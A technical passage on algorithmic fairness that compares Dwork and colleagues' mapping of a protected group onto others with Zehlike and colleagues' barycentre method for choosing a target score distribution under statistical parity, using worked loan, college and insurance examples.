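Their example is a loan advertisement that comes in two versions, one with better terms than the other. S makes up a tenth of the population, and the metric sorts everyone into two clusters by credit. People in the same cluster are very close together, and people in different clusters are very far apart. With 1,000 people, the clusters look like this:

| Cluster | Members of S | Members of T | Total |
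|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| High credit | 10 | 810 | 820 |

For simplicity, let the distance be 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. The Lipschitz condition then requires that everyone in a cluster have the same chance of seeing the better offer, and puts no limit on the difference between clusters. Suppose the vendor loses 1 each time it shows the better offer to someone with low credit or the worse offer to someone with high credit. It will show the better offer to the whole high-credit cluster and to nobody else, which brings its loss to zero. As a result, 90% of T but only 10% of S see the better offer.

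This seems fair in one way, since people who are better able to repay see a more attractive loan. But a vendor hostile to S could replace the worse offer with an openly insulting message. That would drive away 90 of the 100 people in S and only 90 of the 900 in T, leaving 820 customers, of whom 10 would belong to S. The Lipschitz condition does not prevent this, because it limits the probability of each outcome but not its content.

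Adding parity to the full Lipschitz condition would stop the hostile vendor, but it would also leave an honest one with almost no choice. Let a be the chance of the better offer in the low-credit cluster and b the chance in the high-credit cluster. Parity requires

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b,

which is true only if a = b. Dwork and colleagues explain the collapse by following the constraints from one set of people to the next. Nearly all of S has low credit, so parity forces the vendor to treat S much like the high-credit members of T. The Lipschitz condition then forces it to treat the low-credit members of T like S. Everyone ends up with the same chances, and the vendor can choose only what those chances are. Here it would show everybody the better offer and lose 180.

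Allowing small distances within the clusters hardly helps. If two people in the same cluster can be up to 0.02 apart, the average chances of T's low-credit and high-credit members can differ by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Treating members of S as members of T

The alternative gives each member of S a set of stand-ins from T. Write μ(x, y) for the probability that the data owner treats x, a member of S, as if x were y, a member of T. This is similar to metric labelling, except that each person gets a random label instead of a fixed one. The data owner finds these probabilities by solving a linear program:

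minimise the average over all x in S of Σ_y μ(x, y) · d(x, y)

subject to D(μ_x, μ_x′) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair x, x′ in S,

D_tv(μ_S, U_T) ≤ ε,

with μ(x, y) ≥ 0 for every pair, and Σ_y μ(x, y) = 1 for every x in S.

Here μ_x is the full set of probabilities for x, μ_S is the average of these over S, and U_T gives every member of T the same probability. The objective is the average distance between people and their stand-ins. The first constraint gives similar members of S similar stand-ins. The second makes S as a whole cover T evenly, to within ε.

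This program would be the Earthmover program for moving S onto T if ε were 0 and the first constraint were removed. It always has a solution, because the data owner can map every member of S evenly over all of T. It uses T's distribution as the target, a choice that Zehlike and colleagues dispute.

The data owner then adds the vendor's losses on S to its losses on T. For each y in T and each outcome o, the new loss is

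L′(y, o) = L(y, o) + Σ_x μ(x, y) · L(x, o),

where the sum runs over all x in S. The extra term is needed because any decision about y also affects the members of S for whom y stands in. The data owner solves the fairness linear program for T alone, using L′ in place of L. Each member of S then inherits the chances of their stand-ins:

p(x, o) = Σ_y μ(x, y) · p(y, o).

The vendor's total expected loss on T under L′ equals its loss on the whole population under L, so the second program counts everyone.

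In the loan example with ε = 0, the ten high-credit members of S get only high-credit stand-ins from T. Each low-credit member of S has a one in nine chance of a low-credit stand-in and an eight in nine chance of a high-credit one. The vendor then shows the better offer to the high-credit members of T and the worse offer to the low-credit ones. The table gives the chance of seeing the better offer under each approach.

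| Requirement | S, low credit | S, high credit | T, low credit | T, high credit | All of S | All of T | Vendor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition alone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Lipschitz condition and parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 180 |
| Mapping S onto T | 89% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 80 |

The vendor's loss under the mapping is less than half its loss under the collapsed solution. The mapping also prevents a hostile vendor from singling out one group, because replacing the worse offer with an insulting message would drive away a tenth of each group.

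Loosening the tolerance to ε = 0.18 would reduce the vendor's loss further, to 62. Then 72% of S would see the better offer, which is exactly four fifths of T's 90%.

The data owner can also leave out the extra term in L′, so that the vendor has no say over what happens to S. Dwork and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. The vendor may ask for it because it knows too little about S, or the vendor may have a special legal status because of past discrimination against S.

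Leaving out the term also protects everyone against a very hostile vendor. Suppose the vendor's losses on T stay the same, but it loses 10 whenever a member of S sees the better offer and nothing when they see the worse one. T is nine times as large as S, so the term counts each member of T as a ninth of a member of S. Showing the better offer to a high-credit member of T therefore adds 10/9 to the loss, while showing the worse one adds 1. The vendor would choose the worse offer for all 1,000 people, which satisfies parity. Without the term, it would again show the better offer to 90% of each group.

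### What the procedure guarantees

Dwork and colleagues prove three properties of the combined classifier M, the first of which is parity up to ε. The second program treats each member of T the same way whether or not that person is standing in for a member of S. It therefore acts as post-processing, which can't widen a difference between two distributions. The mapping spreads S evenly over T to within ε, so the outcomes of the two groups also differ by at most ε.

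M also satisfies the Lipschitz condition within each group. For two members of T, the second program imposes it directly. For two members x and x′ of S, the first program assigns distributions over T that are at most d(x, x′) apart, and mapping members of T to outcomes can't increase that distance.

Between the groups, the guarantee holds only on average and uses total variation distance for D. Take x in S and y in T, and let z run over the stand-ins of x. Then

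D_tv(Mx, My) ≤ Σ_z μ(x, z) · D_tv(Mz, My)

≤ Σ_z μ(x, z) · d(z, y)

≤ d(x, y) + Σ_z μ(x, z) · d(x, z).

The first line holds because x's chances are an average of the stand-ins' chances. The second follows from the Lipschitz condition within T, and the third from the triangle inequality. So the difference in treatment between x and any member of T exceeds the permitted difference by at most the average distance from x to the stand-ins. Averaged over S, this excess is at most the first program's minimum.

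The violations this allows can still be large. In the loan example, a low-credit member of S has an 89% chance of the better offer and a low-credit member of T has none, although the distance between them is 0. The high-credit members of S cause no violation, so the average excess is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, the most the bound allows. The 90 low-credit members of T could fairly say that people with the same credit get much better treatment. Dwork and colleagues accept this as the essence of preferential treatment. They add that relaxing the condition between groups also makes sense if the distances between members of S and T are less reliable than those within each group.

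The bound depends only on how far the mapping moves people, but the kind of difference between the groups may matter too. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment in which Zhou used a different method to equalise outcomes on a standard income dataset. The paper reports that individual fairness is more likely to suffer when the groups differ in average than when they differ in spread, even if the Earthmover distance is the same.

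The procedure handles one protected group. Dwork and colleagues expect it could be extended to several non-overlapping groups, but they leave overlapping groups as an open problem. For example, a woman from a racial minority would be mapped once onto men and once onto the racial majority, and the two mappings might give her different stand-ins.

### Why the cost ignores the order of people

The first program minimises distance, but this does not guarantee that the strongest members of S are matched with the strongest members of T, as the earlier example of four people shows. In that example, the members of S are at 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the members of T are at 0.5 and 0.7, and d is the difference between two positions.

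Let q be the probability that the person at 0.1 gets the stand-in at 0.5. For the mapping to cover T evenly, the person at 0.3 must get the stand-in at 0.7 with the same probability. The total variation distance between their two distributions of stand-ins is then |2q − 1|. The two members of S are 0.2 apart, so the Lipschitz condition requires |2q − 1| ≤ 0.2, and q must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Always matching best with best (q = 1) would break the condition.

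The average distance is

½[0.4q + 0.6(1 − q)] + ½[0.4q + 0.2(1 − q)] = 0.4,

whatever the value of q. Both members of S have to move up the scale, so the average distance is always the average position in T minus the average position in S, or 0.6 − 0.2. How the data owner pairs people makes no difference to it.

*On a solution to the Monge transport problem on the real line* (Juillet, 2019) states the general rule that, on a single scale, every way of moving one distribution onto another has the same linear cost if and only if the two distributions lie entirely on opposite sides of some point. Overlapping groups can have a milder form of the same problem, because if two members of S both stand below the two members of T to whom they are mapped, swapping their destinations leaves the cost unchanged.

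Suppose the second program accepts the members of T with chances of 50% and 70%. The chances in S then depend on which value of q the data owner happens to use among those that give the same total distance.

| q | Chance for the person at 0.1 | Chance for the person at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 62% |

The average in S is 60% in every row, the same as in T, so parity holds. With q = 0.4, however, the weaker member of S has the better chance. The program allows this. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of solutions, so it would return either q = 0.4 or q = 0.6.

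The table also shows that the procedure flattens differences within S. The Lipschitz condition would allow the two members of S to differ by 20 percentage points, as the two members of T do, but they differ by at most 4 points. The first program limits the difference between their stand-ins to 0.2, and the chances of those stand-ins differ by 0.2, so the largest gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

### Protection against choosing the wrong people

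Dwork and colleagues claim that their procedure protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a vendor maintains parity but deliberately chooses the wrong members of S. They compare the procedure with the simpler option of adding parity to the fairness linear program and dropping every constraint between S and T.

The loan example shows a problem with the simpler option. Under that option, a malicious vendor could show the better offer to all 90 low-credit members of S and to none of the ten high-credit members. The offer would then reach 90% of S, the same rate as in T. The Lipschitz condition within S would also hold, because the vendor treats people within each cluster of S alike.

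The mapping prevents a vendor from excluding only the ten high-credit members of S, because they always get the same chances as the high-credit members of T. To exclude them, the vendor would also have to exclude its 810 best customers in T.

The four-person example shows where the protection fails. Under the simpler option, a malicious vendor could accept the person at 0.1 with probability 70% and the person at 0.3 with probability 50%, while doing the opposite in T. The mapping reduces this reversal from 20 percentage points to 4 but doesn't prevent it. With q = 0.4, even an honest vendor that prefers the stronger member of T favours the weaker member of S.

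The vendor can't choose q, because the first program doesn't use the vendor's losses. If the data owner picks q = 0.6, the order in S follows the order in T, and the vendor can favour the weaker member of S only by favouring the weaker member of T too. So the claim is right about deliberate sabotage, provided that the data owner breaks ties sensibly, but the paper gives no rule for doing so. Minimizing a penalty that rises faster than distance, such as squared distance, would give q = 0.6 here.

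Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, show that the choice of matching matters for any method that equalises outcomes. They prove that any classifier giving two groups the same distribution of predictions implies a transport map between the groups, even if its designers never considered one. In their example, both groups are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. One classifier accepts the upper half of each group, and another accepts the upper half of one group and the lower half of the other. Both accept 50% of each group, but the second in effect matches people who are half the scale apart.

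Minimising distance rules out the second classifier, because the distance is zero when each person is matched with someone at the same position. The linear cost therefore protects people well when the groups overlap a great deal. But Dwork and colleagues designed their procedure for groups that are far apart, where the protection is weakest.

A biased metric can also create the problem. Suppose the scale underrates both members of S by 0.3, so their true positions are 0.4 and 0.6. With the true positions, the average distance would be 0.2 − 0.1q, and the program would pick q = 0.6, the best value for the stronger member. On the biased scale, both members of S fall below everyone in T, and all the permitted values of q give the same average distance. The distances within S are still correct, but minimizing the average distance no longer favors preserving the order of its members.

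### Adjusting the metric instead

Alternatively, Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the original fairness linear program and changing the metric. The new metric d′ should approximate d as well as possible while making the Earthmover distance between S and T small. The Lipschitz condition under d′ then keeps the outcomes of the two groups close for every vendor. Dwork and colleagues would change the distances between members of S and members of T but keep those within each group the same, except perhaps for rescaling.

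Dwork et al. connect this approach with one philosophy of affirmative action. On this view, the original metric misses potential that people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources. One of the strongest people in S should therefore count as similar to one of the strongest in T, even if the original metric puts that person closer to somebody weaker. Some college admissions offices do something like this when they add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

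The two approaches justify equal outcomes differently. A vendor that uses the mapping accepts the original metric and knowingly treats some similar people differently. A vendor that adjusts the metric treats similar people similarly throughout, on the grounds that the original metric was wrong about who is similar. If a low-credit member of T complained that a low-credit member of S was treated better, this second vendor would answer that the two were never similar.

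For the four people, the obvious adjustment is to add 0.4 to both members of S. They move to 0.5 and 0.7, the Earthmover distance falls to 0, and every classifier that satisfies the condition under d′ also satisfies parity. A lender that accepts each person with a probability equal to their adjusted position would give the members of S chances of 50% and 70%, preserving their order and the difference between them.

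But the optimisation doesn't necessarily lead to this adjustment, because two different metrics bring the Earthmover distance to 0 without changing any distance within a group. Under one, the person at 0.1 is at distance 0 from the person at 0.5, and the person at 0.3 is at distance 0 from the person at 0.7. The other matches 0.1 with 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.5, so a lender giving the members of T chances of 50% and 70% would have to give the weaker member of S 70% and the stronger one 50%.

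Dwork and colleagues do not specify how to measure the quality of an approximation, and the choice between the two metrics here depends on that measure. The changes to the four distances between the groups add up to 1.2 for both metrics, and the squares of the changes add up to 0.48 for both. The largest single change is 0.4 for the first metric and 0.6 for the second, so a regulator who minimised the largest change would pick the first. Under either sum the metrics tie, and the regulator has to add the rule that the strongest members of one group correspond to the strongest members of the other, which comes from the philosophy rather than the optimisation.

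In the loan example, the only way to reduce the Earthmover distance to 0 while preserving all distances within each group is to count the 90 low-credit members of S as equivalent to the 810 high-credit members of T, and the 10 high-credit members of S as equivalent to the 90 low-credit members of T. The best borrowers in S would then get the same treatment as the worst in T.

Adding one unit of credit to everyone in S avoids this. The low-credit members of S are then level with the high-credit members of T, and the other ten members of S are above everyone else. If distances above 1 count as 1, the remaining Earthmover distance is 0.1, so the two groups' rates can still differ by up to 10 percentage points.

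Adding the same number of points to every score in S assumes that unequal access to resources lowered each score by the same amount. If a student from a prosperous family in S scores 1300 and an equally able student from a poor family in S scores 1200, adding 150 points to both leaves them 100 points apart. Dwork and colleagues' proposal would keep that gap, because it corrects comparisons between the groups and relies on the metric within each group.

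## Why statistical parity does not settle the target distribution

The mapping in the previous section spreads the protected group S evenly over everyone else, T. Zehlike and colleagues object that statistical parity gives no reason to prefer this target to any other. Their objection can be set out in four steps:

1. Parity holds exactly when all groups have the same distribution of scores.
2. Any distribution can be the common one.
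3. Parity therefore can't select a distribution.
4. Dwork and colleagues nevertheless use the distribution of T, which the critics call the privileged group, so they need some other reason for it.

Statistical parity means that a person's score is independent of their group, so the share of each group that falls in any range of scores must equal the share of the whole population in that range. Every group therefore has the same distribution of scores as the population, and as every other group.

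The second step is nearly trivial, because if everyone gets a new score drawn at random from the same distribution, regardless of their old score, every group ends up with that distribution. Zhou (2024), in *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning*, uses such a random assignment to prove that two groups can always be given the same target distribution, whichever target is chosen.

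Random draws satisfy parity but make the scores useless. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more practical rule, which finds a person's rank within their own group and returns the score at the same rank in the target distribution. This rule satisfies parity for every target, so the loss function alone determines which target is best. Squared error and absolute error generally lead to different targets.

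Later papers often state that the target needs a separate justification. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) separate the problem of choosing a common distribution from that of finding the best way to move the groups onto it. They want the common distribution to keep as much information as possible about the original data, because otherwise predictions suffer. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) similarly requires both that the target be the same for every group and that the data change as little as possible.

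Zhou's thesis is the most explicit that the target is left open. Its method equalises two groups' scores using only the overall distribution of each group, without knowing which group any individual belongs to. Zhou writes that the method "leaves the choice of target distribution open" and suggests two candidates. One lies between the groups and changes the data least, and the other is the distribution on which an existing prediction model was trained, so that the model keeps working. In one test with 10,000 simulated applicants, the groups had average exam scores of about −10 and 1, and Zhou chose a bell curve centred on −5 as the target. The gap between the two groups' distributions shrank as Zhou tightened the constraint, even though the choice of −5 was arbitrary.

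Allowing a tolerance in statistical parity leaves the choice of target distribution even more open. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) note in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* that strict parity reduces the problem to choosing one common distribution, while approximate parity lets each group have its own, as long as the distributions stay close. The tolerance ε in the first program of Dwork and colleagues has the same effect.

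### A target made of people

The 2012 algorithm specifies a target, but critics object that the choice lacks a reason. The earlier loan example, in which 90% of T, 10% of S and 82% of the whole population have high credit, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the data owner could use any of these three as the target, and the vendor always showed the better offer to the high-credit people in the target and to nobody else. All three targets would satisfy parity exactly, but the share of each group seeing the better offer would be 90% with T as the target, 82% with the whole population and 10% with S.

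The critics discuss distributions of scores, whereas the target in Dwork et al. (2012) is a distribution over people. Their objection still applies, because if each member of S receives the score of a stand-in from T, S ends up with T's distribution of scores. But choosing the distribution over people doesn't determine the outcomes, because the reweighted loss L′ also counts the vendor's losses on S.

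This can change T's treatment drastically, even if the vendor is not hostile to S. Suppose the vendor loses 11 whenever it shows the better offer to someone with low credit, because defaults are expensive, and 1 whenever it shows the worse offer to someone with high credit. If it considered only T, it would show the better offer to all 810 high-credit members. But under the mapping, its choice for these 810 people also applies to 80 low-credit and 10 high-credit members of S. Showing all of them the better offer costs 80 × 11 = 880, while showing them the worse one costs 810 + 10 = 820. The vendor therefore shows everybody the worse offer, and the share of T that sees the better offer falls from 90% to zero.

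Dwork and colleagues impose T's existing outcomes on S only in the version in which the data owner leaves S out of the loss.

The word "privileged" also comes from the critics. The 2012 algorithm doesn't check which group is better off. If S had the higher scores, the same procedure would move S down. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which moves all groups towards a middle distribution. A generally disadvantaged group that does exceptionally well in one setting would lose part of its advantage there. Zehlike and colleagues therefore recommend checking how the groups perform before applying the method.

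### The reasons in the 2012 paper

Most of the reasons Dwork and colleagues give for their procedure would support other targets equally well. For example, if distances between the groups are less reliable than distances within them, that is a reason to relax the Lipschitz condition between the groups, but it would justify mapping T onto S just as well as mapping S onto T.

"Fairness Through Awareness" introduces the procedure as preferential treatment for cases where members of S are less likely to be "qualified". This implies raising S toward T, since nobody would call it preferential treatment to bring T down to the level of S. But it doesn't determine how far to raise S, because any target above S's own distribution would give S some preference. In the loan example, using the whole population as the target would raise S's rate from 10% to 82%, most of the way to T's 90%.

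*Fairness Through Awareness* aims to stop a vendor from deliberately selecting the wrong members of S, but this doesn't require T to be the target distribution. An order-preserving map of S onto the whole population would protect the strongest members of S in the same way.

The best argument for T is undeveloped potential, which supports the mapping as well as adjusting the metric. If S would have had the same distribution as T with equal access to resources, T's distribution is a reasonable estimate of what S could have achieved. This depends on T's scores being accurate. Suppose the two groups are equally able, and T scores higher only because its members can afford coaching for the test. S's distribution would then be the better estimate of ability, and a target based on T would extend the effect of coaching to everyone's scores.

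There is also a practical case for using T's distribution as the target, which the paper comes close to making. A vendor may have done no market research on S, and metric labelling starts by building a metric on T alone. If the target is made up of members of T, the data owner can rely on the losses and distances it knows best, and only 100 of the 1,000 people need stand-ins. A middle distribution is harder to construct in this framework, since a similarity metric doesn't supply a third person halfway between two others. These are good engineering reasons to choose T, but they don't show that its distribution is fairer than another.

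### Fixed cut-offs and fixed numbers of places

The choice of target distribution doesn't always affect who succeeds. In an example from Zehlike and colleagues, two equally large groups apply to a college. Their score distributions have the same symmetric shape, but one group's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 1. If the college admits the top half of applicants by raw score, it takes everyone from the higher-scoring group and nobody from the lower-scoring one.

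The critics map both groups onto a distribution that runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The table compares this target with two others, for a college that accepts every score above 0.5 and for one with places for half of the applicants.

| Target | Range of fair scores | Accepted with a cut-off at 0.5 | Accepted with places for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher group | 0.5 to 1 | Everyone | Upper half of each group |
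| Middle | 0.25 to 0.75 | Upper half of each group | Upper half of each group |
| Lower group | 0 to 0.5 | No one | Upper half of each group |

The choice of target determines whether the college is full or empty when the cut-off is fixed, but if the number of places is fixed instead, the college admits the same individuals under all three targets.

This is true in general for order-preserving maps onto continuous targets, where continuous means that no single score belongs to a positive share of people. Let u be a person's rank, the share of their own group with raw scores at or below theirs. Let Q(u) be the score at rank u in the target. As Wang and colleagues describe, an order-preserving map gives that person the fair score Q(u). The proof has three steps:

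1. If the raw scores within each group have no ties, the ranks in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 1.
2. If the target is continuous, Q(u) always rises with u. One person therefore has a higher fair score than another exactly when they have a higher rank, even if they belong to different groups.
3. The ranks don't depend on the target, so every continuous target puts the whole population in the same order. A college with places for a share q of applicants admits everyone with a rank above 1 − q, which is a share q of each group.

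Replacing one continuous target with another applies the same increasing function to everyone's fair score. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) imposes parity only at chosen quantiles and presents a related property as an advantage, namely that these constraints stay the same under any increasing transformation of the score.

The result fails if the target creates ties. Suppose half of the target lies at 0.4 and the other half at 0.8. A college with places for half the applicants would still admit the upper half of each group, but one with places for a quarter would have to draw lots among the applicants at 0.8. In an extreme case that Zhou mentions, every applicant gets the maximum exam score. Parity holds, but the college can no longer tell who is qualified.

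Ties and small groups also cause trouble in practice. In one experiment, Zehlike and colleagues gave 100,000 simulated people whole-number scores between 3 and 88, then ran their algorithm at the setting that should leave every score unchanged. Only about 75% of the top 2,000 or so people in the new ranking had been in the same top group in the old one. The researchers attribute this to groups that are too small or vary too little within a range of scores, and recommend using the raw scores at that setting.

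The result doesn't fully cover the 2012 mapping either, because that mapping doesn't always preserve order, as the earlier example of four people showed. When it doesn't, changing the target could also change which members of S the mapping favours.

### University places, loans and prices

If a university has 300 places and 1,000 applicants, the choice of target does not affect whom it admits. Under any continuous target, it admits the top 30% of each group. The choice matters if the university also requires a minimum score or awards larger scholarships for higher scores.

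Loans are different because a bank typically sets a cut-off and is willing to lend to everybody above it. Only the share of people above the cut-off in the target matters for the decision to lend. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) makes this share an explicit part of its fairness condition. The condition requires the groups to have the same share of people at or below a threshold and the same distribution above it, but not below it. The user can fix that share in advance or choose the one that minimises prediction error.

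Minimising error can give a different acceptance rate from mapping everyone onto the middle distribution. In the college example, with scores spread evenly over each group's range and a threshold of 0.5, the two people at rank u, one from each group, have raw scores of u/2 and 0.5 + u/2. Keeping both from being above the threshold only requires lowering the second score to 0.5, a squared change of u²/4. Putting both above it with the same score requires squared changes that add up to at least 1/8. The first option has the smaller squared change up to a rank of about 0.71, so the rule with the least error accepts 29% of each group. Mapping everyone onto the middle distribution accepts 50% of each. Both rules satisfy statistical parity, which gives no reason to prefer one rate to the other.

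A bank that knows how the scores were changed can also cancel the effect of the choice of target. Suppose the target is the higher group's distribution. An applicant with a fair score of 0.75 has a raw score of 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the group, which average 0.5. If the bank wants this average to be at least 0.5, it will raise its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75. If the target is the lower group's distribution, it will reduce the cut-off to 0.25. In both cases it lends to the upper half of each group, as it would with the middle target and a cut-off of 0.5. Zehlike and colleagues expect banks to know the distribution of fair scores, so a regulator that wants the target to affect lending would probably have to control the cut-off as well.

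Better scores also bring better loan terms in their example, and loan terms, like insurance premiums, depend on a score's level as well as its rank. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that gender may not determine the price of insurance, and Zehlike and colleagues suggest that car insurers could comply by giving men and women the same distribution of risk scores. Suppose an insurer has 500 female customers whose expected claims average €400 and 500 male customers whose expected claims average €600, and sets each premium equal to the customer's risk score. The insurer expects to pay €500,000 in claims.

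| Target | Average premium | Total premiums | Result for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's distribution | €400 | €400,000 | Loses €100,000 |
| Middle distribution | €500 | €500,000 | Breaks even |
| Men's distribution | €600 | €600,000 | Gains €100,000 |

Under all three targets, the customers are in the same order of risk, and men and women pay the same on average. But the average woman pays €200 more under the men's distribution than under the women's. The insurer could offset this by changing its formula, for example by adding €100 to every premium based on the women's distribution.

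*Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) extends statistical parity so that experts can specify properties of the distribution that all groups share, using wages under a spending limit as an example. If an employer has 1,000 staff and €40 million to pay them, the average wage in the target distribution can't exceed €40,000. This limit rules out many distributions that satisfy parity, but the employer could still pay everyone nearly the same or pay a few people far more than the rest.

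## Candidate target distributions compared

Statistical parity doesn't specify a target distribution, so researchers usually compare candidates by a penalty based on how far people's scores have to move to reach the target. Which target has the lowest penalty depends on how fast the penalty rises with distance and how much weight each group gets. Suppose the raw scores of the 100 people in S are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and those of the 900 people in T from 0.5 to 1. The two distributions then have the same shape and are 0.5 apart.

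### The barycentre

Zehlike and colleagues choose the barycentre. If a map f moves each person in a group from a raw score x to a fair score f(x), its squared transport cost is the average of (x − f(x))² over the group. Write W₂²(P, R) for the lowest squared cost of turning distribution P into distribution R. The barycentre is the distribution R that minimises

Σ w_k · W₂²(P_k, R),

where the sum runs over all groups, P_k is the raw distribution of group k, and w_k is that group's share of the population. Agueh and Carlier proved in 2011 that exactly one such distribution exists if the raw distributions are continuous and have finite variance.

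On a single scale, the barycentre's score at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' scores at that rank, because a weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the numbers being averaged. The middle person in S has a raw score of 0.25 and the middle person in T has 0.75, so both get a fair score of 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.7. Everyone in S gains 0.45 and everyone in T loses 0.05, and the fair scores run from 0.45 to 0.95.

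The barycentre therefore lies nine tenths of the way from S to T. Zehlike and colleagues present it as a "middle ground" that doesn't impose the majority's distribution on everybody else. That fits their college example well because the two groups are the same size, but when the minority is small, the barycentre is almost the majority's distribution. If S made up 1% of the population, members of T would lose only 0.005.

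Weighting by size has the practical advantage of leaving the overall average score unchanged, as Hu and colleagues point out. Suppose an insurer has 900 female customers with expected claims of €400 each and 100 male customers with expected claims of €600 each. It expects to pay €420,000 in total. Under the size-weighted barycentre the average premium is €420, which covers the expected claims exactly. A target halfway between the groups would raise the average premium to €500, and the insurer would collect €80,000 more than it expects to pay.

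### Moving part of the way

The Continuous Fairness Algorithm of Zehlike and colleagues computes the barycentre and finds, for each group k, the map f_k that reaches it at the lowest squared cost. It then gives each person the fair score

(1 − θ) · x + θ · f_k(x),

where θ is a number from 0 to 1. At θ = 0 everybody keeps their raw score, and at θ = 1 the groups have the same distribution. At θ = 0.5, the scores in S run from 0.225 to 0.725 and those in T from 0.475 to 0.975, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Zehlike and colleagues leave the value of θ to regulators and courts.

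The squared transport distance is proportional to θ², so going halfway removes half of the gap with a quarter of the squared distance needed to remove all of it. In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) use their earlier proof that no other adjustment leaves the same gap with a smaller squared distance, if squared transport distances also measure the gap. For a regulator that wants to reduce a disparity without removing it, the early steps therefore achieve a large reduction relative to the squared distance.

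Each group can also have its own θ. With θ = 1 for S and θ = 0 for T, nobody in T loses anything, and a gap of 0.05 remains. Zehlike and colleagues suggest using a higher θ for groups that face several kinds of bias at once, such as black men in a credit market that disadvantages both black people and men. They treat each combination of traits as a group, which handles overlapping groups, a problem Dwork and colleagues left open. But ten yes-or-no traits can produce 1,024 groups, and the algorithm works badly on small groups.

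### What the optimality theorem proves

Zehlike and colleagues write their within-group measure of individual fairness as an error,

E = Σ w_k · average of ½ · |(f_k(x) − f_k(y)) − (x − y)|²,

where the average runs over all pairs x, y in group k. They define the vendor's utility as minus one half of the average squared distance between raw and fair scores.

They prove that at θ = 1 the barycentre and the optimal transport maps onto it maximise the vendor's utility and minimise E among all common targets and maps onto them. If each person has a single score, these maps also preserve the order within each group.

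The utility result holds because the barycentre, by definition, minimises this squared distance. People keep their order because reversing two of them always raises the total squared distance. For example, moving people from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.7 in order gives a total of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, while crossing them over gives 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

The proof for E starts from the change in each person's score, f_k(x) − x. E is the variance of this change within a group, averaged over the groups. An average square is always the variance plus the square of the average, so

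average squared change = E + Σ w_k · (average change in group k)².

If we shift every group so that its average score is 0, and consider only targets whose average is also 0, the last term is zero and E equals the squared cost. The barycentre of the shifted groups then minimises both. Shifting the groups and the target back doesn't affect E, because it adds the same amount to every change within a group.

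The last step also shows that the theorem can't determine where the target should lie, because E doesn't change when the whole target shifts. In the example, E is 0 for the barycentre, T's distribution, S's distribution and any other distribution of the same shape. The target lies nine tenths of the way to T only because of the vendor's utility. Zehlike and colleagues object to using T's distribution as the target, but their measure of individual fairness gives no reason here to prefer the barycentre.

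E helps determine the shape of the target. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) contains an invented example in which women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. If the groups are equally large, a bell-curve target with a standard deviation of 75 gives E = 625, while one with the women's standard deviation of 100 gives E = 1,250. The target's average does not affect either value.

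The argument for the barycentre's location therefore rests mainly on utility. Zehlike and colleagues argue that scores lose usefulness at an increasing rate as they move away from the truth, which a squared cost reflects. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) gives a more exact reason. It proves that, when the raw score is the best possible prediction, the smallest average squared departure from it under parity equals the size-weighted cost of reaching the barycentre. A vendor that wants accurate predictions, such as an insurer, has good reason to care about this, but a bank with a cut-off at 0.5 loses nothing when a score falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

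### Why linear cost favours the larger group

The barycentre is no longer the target with the lowest cost when the cost is linear, as it is in the Earthmover distance. The table gives the average change in each group and the average cost per person for five targets.

| Target | Change in S | Change in T | Linear cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S's distribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
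| Midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Whole population's distribution | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Size-weighted barycentre | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| T's distribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Choosing the barycentre instead of T's distribution reduces the change for each of 100 people in S by 0.05, but imposes a change of 0.05 on each of 900 people in T. This raises the total under a linear cost. It lowers the total under a squared cost, because the last 0.05 of a long move adds more to the cost than a separate move of 0.05. The squared cost falls by 0.0475 per person in S, or 4.75 in total, and rises by 0.0025 per person in T, or 2.25 in total.

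T's distribution minimises the linear cost whenever T is the larger group, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. Write W₁ for the Earthmover distance. For any target R,

0.1 · W₁(S, R) + 0.9 · W₁(T, R)

= 0.1 · [W₁(S, R) + W₁(T, R)] + 0.8 · W₁(T, R)

≥ 0.1 · W₁(S, T).

The last line uses the triangle inequality. T's distribution reaches this lower bound exactly, since its distance from itself is 0.

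When T is larger than S, this helps justify the choice Dwork and colleagues made. The choice also suits their framework, because the Earthmover distance obeys the triangle inequality whenever the similarity metric d does.

Linear cost is also the average share of people whose decisions change, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A person's decision changes only if the cut-off lies between their raw and fair scores. On average, this happens to 5% of people with T's distribution and 9% with the barycentre.

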